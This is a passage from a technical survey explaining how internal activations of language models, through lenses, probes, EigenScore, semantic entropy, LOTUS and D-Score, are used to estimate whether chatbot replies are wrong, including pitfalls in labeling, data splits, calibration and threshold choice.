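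A number that $W$ discards can still affect the reply if it appears in a middle layer. For example, a later layer might add to the Canberra coordinate whenever the third number is negative, which would change the final probabilities. After the last layer, there is no later layer to use the number, so it has no effect on the next token. In real models, the vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state, so $W$ probably discards few directions completely, but some may have very little effect.

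Gurnee and colleagues studied which internal content a model can put into words. The J-lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. They found that only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at a time. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. The part of a hidden state in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction in the model's hidden states, the model answered "Rugby" instead.

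To compare the J-space with everything outside it, the researchers then obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the hidden state after a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the typical concept vector's variance lay in the J-space. Yet when they swapped just that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector and scaled the change to the same size.

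This result is partly built into the method, since the J-lens selects directions for their effect on output tokens. The experiments on unspoken intermediate steps are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping that direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space content fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

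Content outside the J-space still affects what the model writes. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Such routine processing seems to use information about the language that the replacement doesn't change. Anthropic's companion article, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this processing to the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture without their awareness.

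The study suggests one reason a probe might detect errors that a chatbot can't report when asked whether it is sure. The chatbot's answer would depend mainly on the J-space, while a probe can use the whole hidden state. However, Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether wrong answers leave any sign outside the J-space. They also used short constructed prompts instead of long conversations, and the basic J-lens only covers concepts that correspond to a single token.

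### Agreement between layers

A lens can also be used to check whether a model's layers lead to the same answer. This check may help estimate reliability, because an answer that emerges gradually over many layers may deserve more trust than one that appears only at the end, even if both have the same final probability.

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, tested this on tool calls, the short commands that a language model writes to operate other software. An incorrect call can do real damage, such as deleting files, so the system needs to estimate whether a call is right before executing it. Their method, model-internal confidence estimation (MICE), has four steps:

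1. The model writes its tool call as usual.
2. At every earlier layer, the logit lens gives the most probable token for each position in the call, which produces one preliminary version of the whole call per layer.
3. BERTScore, a similarity measure that compares texts by the vectors a separate language model assigns to their tokens, compares each preliminary version with the final call.
4. A classifier combines these similarities with the model's raw confidence, which is the product of the final probabilities of the call's tokens, and estimates the chance that the call is right.

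For a model with 32 layers, the classifier receives 31 similarities and one confidence value. Subramani and colleagues tried logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. They trained on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested on another 750, using three small Llama models. A call counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference call. The reference calls came from simulated scenarios that GPT-3.5 helped produce.

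Raw confidence was badly calibrated, with errors between 0.184 and 0.312 on a smoothed version of ECE. The random forest reduced the error to between 0.032 and 0.041. But two simple baselines did about as well without any information from earlier layers. Their estimate for each call was the share of training calls with similar raw confidence that had been right.

The similarities were more useful for deciding which calls to execute. Executing a correct call earned one point, holding back earned none, and executing a wrong call incurred a penalty. Averaged over a wide range of penalties, the random forest earned 0.144, 0.104 and 0.095 points per call for the three models, while the better baseline earned 0.118, 0.063 and 0.057. The advantage was statistically significant for two of the three models at high penalties and for none at low penalties. When tested on tools missing from its training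 data, MICE did no better than baselines trained on all the tools.

Raw confidence remained the most important input, with about three times the weight of any other feature in the random forest. In the logistic regression, confidence alone performed about as well as the full set of features. Agreement between layers therefore seems to help somewhat, but only with a classifier flexible enough to use it. The later half of the layers was more useful than the earlier half, which fits with the logit lens producing seemingly random text in the first two-thirds of the model.

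Disagreement between layers is also an unreliable sign of error on its own. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, and finally 49 in successive layers. The layers disagreed because the model was doing the calculation in steps, and 49 is correct. Conversely, a model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital may favor that wrong answer in every readable layer. A classifier trained on one kind of task can learn how much disagreement is normal for that task, but it would probably need new training data for a chatbot that alternates between arithmetic, trivia and advice.

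### Predicting correctness from the first token

If a reply's reliability could be estimated from its beginning, a chatbot could stop or look something up before writing the rest. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained random forests on the hidden state at the first output token to predict whether the whole answer would be right. They used six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-4o judged the TriviaQA answers against the reference answers. None of the questions were part of a longer conversation.

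Interpreting the headline accuracy of about 75% requires knowing how often the models answered correctly. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a classifier that labels every answer as right is 70% accurate but finds no errors. The TriviaQA results below include this baseline.

| Model | Always choosing the commoner label | First-token classifier | First-token AUROC | Logit lens AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
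| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 75.9% | 0.647 | 0.790 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 67.9% | 0.631 | 0.847 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 70.2% | 0.647 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 78.5% | 0.616 | 0.747 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 78.2% | 0.774 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 74.9% | 0.735 | 0.812 |

The first-token classifier averaged 74% across the six models, about 11 points above the baseline. The improvement was 5 points for Gemma and more than 21 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On MMLU, the average was also 74%, against a baseline of 62%. These figures use the best layer for each model, so they may be slightly too high.

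The last column comes from a different classifier, which used logit lens features from every layer and token position. These included the rank of the token the model eventually chose and the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many tokens. Liu and colleagues write that the hidden states performed nearly as well as these features, which is roughly true of accuracy. But the average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.68 for the hidden states and 0.81 for the lens features, a large difference for ranking replies by risk. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the hidden states, because their classifier used only one layer and one token.

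The researchers also asked each model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a rating given after the answer had an AUROC of 0.783, almost the same as that of the lens features. For the two Llama 2 models, similar ratings scored 0.51 and 0.54, close to chance. On MMLU, the lens features did better than self-ratings for all six models.

The tuned lens was no better than the logit lens at predicting correctness in the three models where Liu and colleagues could compare them, although its translations are more accurate. This may be because a classifier that receives separate features for each layer can correct for some of the logit lens's systematic errors. For example, it can learn that an entropy of 5 is normal at layer 10 but unusual at layer 30.

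In all six models, features from the earlier layers together gave a higher AUROC than features from the final layer alone, although the most important individual features came from the final layer. The earlier layers also supplied many more features. This comparison does not measure how much they add to a strong score based on the output probabilities.

Another feature measured how much each feed-forward step changed the logit lens's probabilities, on the theory that large changes indicate knowledge stored in the model. Its AUROC was 0.715 to 0.768 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU. An internal feature may therefore work for one question format but be nearly useless for another, even when both test factual knowledge.

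### Dating an error to a layer

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding the layer at which a model starts to favor an incorrect interpretation. Most of the tests use short questions with an ambiguous word, such as "I am in a forest. I see a trunk. Is it an automobile part?" A model that answers "Yes" has misread "trunk" as a car part.

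At each layer, the method applies $W$ to the hidden state at the answer position, as the logit lens does, and keeps the highest-scoring words. The researchers divide these into words that fit the intended meaning and words that fit the competing one. They then calculate a contextual alignment score (CAS), where $C$ is the set of words that fit, $V$ is the set of all the words kept, and $u_v$ is the row of $W$ for word $v$:

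$$\text{CAS}_\ell = \frac{\sum_{v \in C} |\cos(h_\ell, u_v)|}{\sum_{v \in V} |\cos(h_\ell, u_v)|}$$

The method marks three layers. The onset is where the score begins a sustained fall, the inversion is where it first drops below 0.8, and the commitment is where it becomes low and stays low. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B had to interpret "bank" in a prompt about a river. At layer 15, most of the words concerned rivers and water. By layers 23 and 27, words about money predominated, and the model gave the financial meaning.

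The main quantitative evidence is a correlation of −0.863 between the score at the final layer and the error rate. But the output layer chooses the next token by a very similar comparison between the last hidden state and the rows of $W$, so a strong correlation at the final layer is expected and doesn't show that the onset or inversion layers are located correctly.

The formula can indicate an inversion even when the river meaning is still well ahead. For example, if the cosine similarities are 0.3 for "river", 0.2 for "water" and 0.2 for "money", the score is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, which the method counts as an inversion. Because the formula uses absolute values, a similarity of −0.3 for "river" would count in favor of the river meaning as much as 0.3. The method also shares the logit lens's weakness in early layers, where a falling score could result from a change of coordinates.

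The paper also draws arrows between words to show how one supports another. To calculate an arrow from "river" to "money", it replaces the prompt word most closely associated with "river" and measures how much the final probability of "money" falls. This can show which parts of the prompt affected the answer but not which layer introduced the error, because the probability is measured at the end of the model. The paper doesn't report the more direct test of removing one layer's update at a time and checking whether the right answer returns. It reports that language models rated its explanations as more faithful than those from other methods, with an average of 0.71 compared with 0.59 for the next best, but a convincing explanation can still name the wrong layer.

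The score can't be used to estimate the reliability of new replies because someone must know the intended meaning in advance. A developer could use it to form hypotheses about known errors. The four models in the main test had at most about a billion parameters. The method also has trouble with answers that take several tokens, which would include most chatbot replies.

Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence that a model's interpretation can become fixed at a particular depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. At each layer, they measured whether the hidden state was closer to the first country's or the second's. In early layers, it moved gradually from one to the other as they changed the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to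 one and then switched abruptly to the other. The measurement compares hidden states only within each layer, so a change of coordinates between layers can't produce the effect. However, the mixed input has no correct interpretation, so the experiment can locate the layer where an interpretation becomes fixed but not the source of a mistake.

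## How is a reliability score built from activations?

A developer can estimate whether a reply is wrong without knowing which layer introduced the error, as long as the hidden states behind right and wrong replies differ measurably. To build a score from this difference, the developer collects prompts and replies, labels the replies, stores the hidden states and reduces them to one vector per reply. The developer then trains a probe on these vectors, calibrates its output, sets a threshold and tests the result on new prompts. A mistake in one step can change the measured AUROC more than the choice of method does.

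### Collecting and labeling replies

The prompts used to fit a probe should resemble those that users will send, and the dialogue model itself should write the replies, with the same settings and chat format as in normal use. Many researchers use trivia questions instead because short answers are easier to label. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from two open-weight models, capped each answer at 64 tokens and left out the chat format. A probe fitted to answers like these may not work on a chatbot's longer replies.

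The labels are often noisy. Checking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers usually compare each reply with a reference answer automatically. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the chatbot replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The shared word is all of the reference but only a sixth of the reply, so the score is 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, this correct reply counts as wrong. If the reference is instead "The capital of Australia is Canberra," the incorrect reply "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

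The cut-off also affects how good a detector appears to be. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested their method on LLaMA-7B's answers to CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a text. When they raised the ROUGE-L cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the method's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835, although only the labels had changed. Developers who rely on automatic labels should first have people check a sample.

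### Choosing a token position and a layer

A 200-token reply from a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state produces about 26 million numbers, or 52 megabytes at two bytes each. Ten thousand such replies would take up more than 500 gigabytes. Most researchers therefore save only a few layers or token positions, or pool the tokens before saving.

The token position limits what the score can measure. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) compares hidden states from the last token of the prompt and the last token of the reply. With the prompt's last token, a chatbot can estimate the risk before generating a reply. However, that hidden state is the same whichever reply the model then produces, so if the model sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney" to the same prompt, both answers get the same score.

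Researchers should choose the pooling method and the layer on separate validation data, because choosing them on the test data inflates the result. Suppose the probes for all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 32 measurements would average about 0.74. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it still favors methods that try more layers. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids this by selecting the layer on a separate development set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests six layers and reports the best one for each combination of model and probe.

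A developer also can't copy the choice of layer from another model. Sharma and colleagues used layers 15 to 23 for both of their models. These were close to the best choice for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but for Llama 3.1 8B, layers 3 to 11 gave a higher AUROC on both datasets they checked (0.916 against 0.894, and 0.840 against 0.825). Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer in three Qwen3 models was typically 7 to 11 layers before the end.

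### Keeping test questions out of training

The developer should split the data so that all replies to the same question are in the same set. The developer then fits the probe on the training set, uses the validation set to choose the layer, calibrate the output and set the threshold, and uses the test set only once, for the final measurement.

Sharma and colleagues measured what happens when researchers divide the replies instead. With ten replies per question and a random 75% of replies in the training set, the chance that a question ends up in both sets is

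$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

Almost every test question therefore also appears in the training data. This overlap raised the AUROC of HARP, a detector that uses the directions in the last hidden state that least affect token scores, from 0.677 to 0.810 on one dataset. On the same dataset, the AUROC of the researchers' own detector rose from 0.793 to 0.911.

Even when the data is divided by question, a detector can benefit from recognizing hard questions. The researchers' test set increased this benefit because it included every question that the model had answered wrongly in all ten attempts. They therefore also calculated the AUROC using only pairs of right and wrong replies to the same question. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, this lowered the AUROC for Qwen from 0.775 to 0.678 with HARP and from 0.878 to 0.821 with the researchers'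 own detector, so their detector depended less on differences between questions.

### Calibrating the output

Platt scaling corrects a poorly calibrated score with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted on the validation replies:

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Here $s$ is the raw score. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the replies stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can correct more complicated errors but usually needs more labeled replies.

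The method that ranks replies best may not give the best probabilities. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) converted each layer's activations into a distribution with softmax, calculated the KL divergence between every pair of layers, and trained boosted decision trees on these divergences. Their method ranked errors slightly worse than ordinary probes on familiar datasets, by 1.4 to 1.8 points on average. But its probabilities were better by 1.5 to 4.9 points on the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The researchers didn't apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression, either of which might have changed the comparison.

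Calibration can also fail when the share of wrong replies changes. Researchers often train probes on sets of replies that are half right and half wrong. Suppose a probe calibrated on such a set gives a reply a 50% chance of being wrong, but only 10% of the chatbot's replies are wrong in normal use. If nothing else differs between the two settings, that reply actually has a 10% chance of being wrong. The validation set used for calibration should therefore have about the same share of wrong replies as the conversations the chatbot will handle.

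### Setting a threshold

A chatbot that acts on the score needs a threshold above which it flags a reply as risky. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong replies and 15% of the right ones. It then flags 80 wrong replies and 135 right ones, so only 37% of its flags are correct. This share is small despite the low false-alarm rate because there are nine times as many right replies as wrong ones.

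A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms and misses more errors. Suppose it catches 50% of the wrong replies with 3% false alarms. The table compares the total penalty for each policy when a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a missed error has a penalty of either 1 or 10.

| Policy | Wrong replies flagged | Right replies flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
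|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strict threshold | 50 | 27 | 65% | 77 | 527 |
| Loose threshold | 80 | 135 | 37% | 155 | 335 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 900 |

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the strict threshold is best, and the loose one is worse than having no detector. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the loose threshold is best. The two thresholds are equally good when a missed error is 3.6 times as bad. A chatbot that suggests films should probably use the strict threshold, whereas one that gives drug doses may need the loose one or an even looser one.

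With calibrated probabilities, the developer can calculate the threshold directly. If a reply has risk $r$ of being wrong, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of $r \times C_\text{miss}$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-r) \times C_\text{alarm}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$r > \frac{C_\text{alarm}}{C_\text{alarm} + C_\text{miss}}$$

The threshold is 50% for equal costs and about 9% when a miss costs ten times as much.

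Some automatic rules for choosing a threshold don't account for these consequences. In one test, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the square root of the product of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. In the example above, this gives 0.82 for the loose threshold and 0.70 for the strict one, so the rule would choose the loose threshold even for the film chatbot. Choosing the threshold on the test replies also makes the accuracy look better than it will be on new replies.

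### Supervised probes

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) was an early probe for this purpose. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained it on true and false statements in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It is a small neural network that takes a hidden state, passes it through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and outputs a probability that the statement is true (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025). For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

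Azaria and Mitchell tried activations from five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about the test topic. The average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Half of the test statements were true, so guessing would give 50%.

Those results show that a probe can detect something related to truth, but separate statements are a much simpler test than a conversation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that the training statements were all affirmative, and that later researchers concluded the classifier had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in data like its training set. SAPLMA needs a true or false label for every training statement, but only one pass through the model to score a new statement.

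Prompt embedding probes (PEP), which Mrykhin and Malykh introduced in 2026, also learn from correctness labels, but they change the model's input to make the hidden states more useful. The researchers insert $M$ extra vectors among the input vectors of the question and answer. They train these vectors together with a linear probe while the model's own parameters stay fixed:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h})$$

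Here $\tilde{h}$ is the hidden state for the extended input, and $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong. The extra vectors work somewhat like an instruction to check the answer, except that training sets their values directly instead of choosing words. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the method has about 24,600 trainable parameters.

Mrykhin and Malykh tested PEP on trivia, math and medical questions, with 6,473 to 10,000 labeled training answers per dataset. PEP clearly beat a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.856 on trivia, from 0.776 to 0.839 on math and from 0.700 to 0.734 on medicine. For the smallest model, the AUROC on medical questions remained close to chance, at 0.519.

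PEP's computation is mostly in training, because each update requires a calculation through the whole model. Training took about 85 minutes on one high-end GPU for Qwen3-8B on trivia, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on math. Scoring a finished reply also requires running it through the model again with the extra vectors. The researchers didn't compare PEP with a larger probe such as SAPLMA, so part of the gain may come from PEP's extra flexibility. Other supervised designs learn which tokens to weight, combine several probes or score each token separately.

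### EigenScore

A different approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Chen and colleagues measure this agreement inside the model. Their EigenScore uses ten sampled replies and takes the last token's hidden state from a middle layer as the vector for each. It then calculates

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J Z, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

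$Z$ has one column for each of the $K$ replies, and $J$ subtracts each column's average from its entries. The entries of $\Sigma$ then measure how strongly each pair of replies varies together. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma + \alpha I$ measure the spread along separate directions. Adding $\alpha I$, with $\alpha = 0.001$, avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

If two replies have the perpendicular vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both eigenvalues are 2 before adding $\alpha$, and the EigenScore is 0.69. If both replies have the vector (1, −1, 0, 0), the eigenvalues are 4 and 0 before adding $\alpha$, and the score falls to −2.76. The second reply adds no new direction, so one eigenvalue is zero. Adding $\alpha$ makes that eigenvalue slightly positive, and its logarithm is strongly negative. A high score therefore indicates that the replies disagree.

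On the conversational questions in CoQA, the EigenScore's AUROC was 0.765 to 0.804 across three older models, compared with 0.712 to 0.748 for word overlap between the same replies. On TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two, the EigenScore had little advantage over word overlap. CoQA does have several turns per conversation, but these models had no chat training.

The EigenScore needs correctness labels only to set a threshold, but ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one. In a test with up to 40 replies, performance improved until about 15 and then leveled off. More samples don't help when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Chen and colleagues tried to make such answers less consistent by limiting extreme activations near the end of the model. They replaced values in the top and bottom 0.2% with the values at those cut-offs, which raised the EigenScore's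 AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.2 points.

### Semantic entropy and its probes

Semantic entropy also measures disagreement between sampled replies, but it uses their text. The calculation, which Kossen and colleagues describe in detail, has three steps:

1. The model generates several replies to the same prompt, typically ten.
2. A second language model compares replies in pairs. If each reply implies the other, they go into the same group, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer.
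3. The share of replies in each group, $p_k$, gives the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$.

If the answer is Canberra in six replies, Sydney in three and Melbourne in one, the semantic entropy is 0.90. It is 0 when all ten answers match and 2.30 when they all differ. Grouping replies by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. But a question such as "Which city should I visit?" can have high semantic entropy even if none of the replies is wrong.

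The main drawback is the compute needed for sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer replies on average for the same performance. A semantic entropy probe needs only one reply and predicts the entropy from its hidden state.

To train a linear probe, Kossen and colleagues had the model write its most likely reply to each question and saved a hidden state. They then sampled ten more replies, calculated their entropy, and labeled it high or low. They set the cutoff to make the entropies within each group as similar as possible, then fitted the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. Training needs ten extra replies per question but no reference answers. Scoring a new reply requires only one extra dot product.

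The probes predicted the entropy label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they used the last token of the prompt. In one check, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages. This supports the idea that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty and not just to the topic of the question.

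However, the researchers think that recognizing yes-or-no questions was enough for a high AUROC on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, even in early layers. BioASQ contains many of these questions, which tend to have low entropy because there are few possible answers.

The semantic entropy probes averaged within about 3 points of probes trained on correctness labels at detecting wrong answers on datasets included in training. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes were 2 to 11 points better. Sampling ten replies and calculating the entropy directly worked better than predicting it with a probe. Both methods, like the EigenScore, miss errors that the model makes consistently.

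Kossen and colleagues considered short answers unlike normal chatbot use, so they also tested longer replies. These were single sentences of about 100 characters, still far from a typical conversation.

### Low-rank decomposition

Most of these methods use one layer and one token, so they may miss evidence elsewhere in the reply. Sharma and colleagues developed LOTUS to combine information from many layers and all the reply's tokens. To keep the number of features manageable, it uses nine of the model's layers and condenses the tokens before it combines the layers.

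For each of the 3,584 numbers in a Qwen hidden state, LOTUS records the maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile across the reply's tokens. It also records the percentiles of the changes from one layer to the next. These summaries are the same size however long the reply is. Unlike an average, the maximum preserves a value that is high for only one token.

The next step, called Tucker-2 decomposition, compresses each table of summaries $X$, which has one row per layer:

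$$G = U_L^\top X\, U_F$$

$U_L$ combines the layers into four or five weighted mixtures, and $U_F$ combines the features into 64 mixtures. The method chooses $U_L$ and $U_F$ to preserve as much of the sum of the tables' squared entries as possible. For example, if two layers always had identical rows, one mixture could replace both without losing anything. The three compressed tables contain 896 numbers, which a random forest uses to predict whether the reply is wrong. The forest is the only part of the method that requires correctness labels.

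Sharma and colleagues compared several detectors on the same Qwen replies and used separate questions for training and testing. ACT-ViT, a competing method, treats the grid of layers and tokens like an image.

| Method | Uses correctness labels | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.619 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.516 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.621 | 0.562 | 0.708 | 0.635 |
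| HARP | Yes | 0.677 | 0.775 | 0.888 | 0.799 |
| ACT-ViT | Yes | 0.791 | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.828 |
| LOTUS | Yes | 0.793 | 0.878 | 0.917 | 0.879 |

The EigenScore did much worse here than in its original tests. The models, questions and sampling methods differed, and this comparison used each method to score individual replies. The EigenScore and semantic entropy give all ten replies to a question the same score, so neither score distinguishes right replies from wrong ones to the same question.

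The decomposition seems to save storage and computation more than it improves accuracy. A standard compression method, principal component analysis (PCA), performed about as well but needed 40 times as many fitted numbers. Even PCA on the best single layer came within about 1.3 points of LOTUS in all four tests and was slightly better in two. The choice of classifier sometimes mattered more. On NQ-Open, replacing the random forest with logistic regression lowered Qwen's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.692, although it helped slightly on TriviaQA.

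LOTUS also needs a fair number of labels. With 5% of the TruthfulQA training questions (about 30 at most), its AUROC for Qwen was 0.771, compared with 0.878 with the full set. A developer who already has a detector for one model can reuse it for a second model by fitting a linear map from the second model's features to the first's. This requires running both models on the same replies, but no new labels. In four tests, the transferred detector scored 1.8 to 6 points below one trained on the second model's own labels.

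### D-Score

The D-Score, which Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, introduced, has no classifier to train. It assumes that a text containing an error leads the model to represent both the false claim and some conflicting information, which spreads the tokens' hidden states over more directions. The researchers put the hidden states from one layer into a matrix and calculate its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure the strength of each direction. The score is the number of directions that are reasonably strong compared with the strongest:

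$$D = \text{number of } i \text{ for which } \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau$$

If the singular values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and $\tau$ is 3, dividing the largest value by each one gives ratios of 1, 1.7, 2.5 and 10. Three of these are below $\tau$, so the D-Score is 3. A score above a chosen limit counts as a sign of hallucination. The calculation needs one pass over the text and no extra samples, but a developer needs labeled examples to choose the layer, $\tau$ and the limit.

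The AUROC was 0.629 to 0.670 on FAVA-Annotation, where most labels concern factual errors, and 0.573 to 0.615 on RAGTruth summaries, where the labels mark claims that the source doesn't support. These scores are low, though higher than those of the closest earlier method that used singular values. They come from the best-performing layer for each model, but Raimondi and colleagues found that many nearby settings gave similar results in one model, so choosing the best layer may not have inflated the scores much.

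Length is a more serious concern. The D-Score can't exceed the number of tokens, so longer texts can score higher. Longer texts also contain more claims, which makes them more likely to include an error. The score could therefore partly measure length, and the researchers recommend tests that compare texts of similar length.

If their explanation is right, the method should do better on errors the model can recognize, so they repeated the FAVA test without the errors the model failed to identify when asked. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna 7B, but it didn't improve for Llama 2 7B. The Llama 3 result came from only 118 texts.

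With a threshold that allowed about 5% false alarms, the D-Score detected 13% to 18% of the FAVA texts with errors. At 18%, it would flag 18 of the 100 wrong replies in the earlier example, along with 45 correct ones.

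## How well do the scores predict the quality of chatbot replies?

Researchers have tested most of these scores on trivia answers, standalone statements and summaries, so a good result may not hold for a chatbot's replies. Only a few studies used anything close to real dialogue, and one of them used a chatbot that was nearly always wrong.

### Adding doubt to a chatbot's replies

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, worked with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot from Facebook. It was trained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion and then on a smaller set of conversations. They chose the version that people had rated most engaging, not the most accurate one. Its replies had to be at least 20 tokens long, so it couldn't answer with just "I don't know".

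With no source to consult, BlenderBot correctly answered 4.8% of the questions it was given from TriviaQA, a far lower share than any current chat model gets right. It sounded confident in 29% of its replies, and only about one in seven of those was right.

Three people labeled each test reply for confidence and correctness. A reply that gave the right answer but added something false still counted as correct. For example, when asked which city the White Stripes and Kid Rock come from, BlenderBot said the White Stripes were from Jacksonville, Florida, and Kid Rock was from Detroit. The reply counted as correct, apparently because it mentioned Detroit.

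The researchers then trained a "calibrator" to estimate the chance that a reply is right. BlenderBot has an encoder, which processes the user's message, and a decoder, which writes the reply. The calibrator converts each token's hidden state from both parts into a list of 256 numbers, keeps the largest value at each position in the list across all tokens, and passes the result through a small neural network. Mielke and colleagues trained it on BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 questions. They labeled each reply as right or wrong by automatically checking whether it contained an accepted answer. According to human labels, 85% of the replies this check marked as right were right, and it found 91% of the right ones.

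The calibrator's expected calibration error was 0.018, but a low error is easy to achieve when almost every reply is wrong. The researchers compared the share of right replies in each of 20 bins with the bin's midpoint. On that measure, a calibrator that gave every reply the same 4.8% chance of being right would have an error of about 0.023, even though it couldn't distinguish right replies from wrong ones.

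The negative log-likelihood is more informative here:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the probability that the calibrator gave to what happened, so a lower NLL is better. Giving every reply a 4.8% chance of being right produces an NLL of about 0.193. The calibrator achieved 0.165, a moderate improvement, so it did learn something about which replies were right. Its highest estimate was 78%, for the correct claim that the pancreas produces insulin. It also gave 73% to the false claim that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker, who is Darth Vader himself.

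It's doubtful that the calibrator needed hidden states at all. A BERT model trained to predict correctness from the words alone had an NLL of 0.1635, compared with 0.1650 for the full calibrator. One likely reason is that BlenderBot did worse on some kinds of questions, such as those asking "who" or "which". A version of the calibrator with only the encoder's states, which contain the question but not the answer, had an NLL of 0.1802, achieving a little less than half of the full calibrator's improvement over the constant estimate. A version with only the decoder's states did best, at 0.1628.

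Mielke and colleagues used the estimates to control how confident the chatbot sounded:

1. BlenderBot writes its usual reply.
2. The calibrator estimates the chance that the reply is right.
3. A further-trained copy of BlenderBot rewrites the reply. It uses confident wording if the estimate is above 37.5% and hedged wording otherwise.

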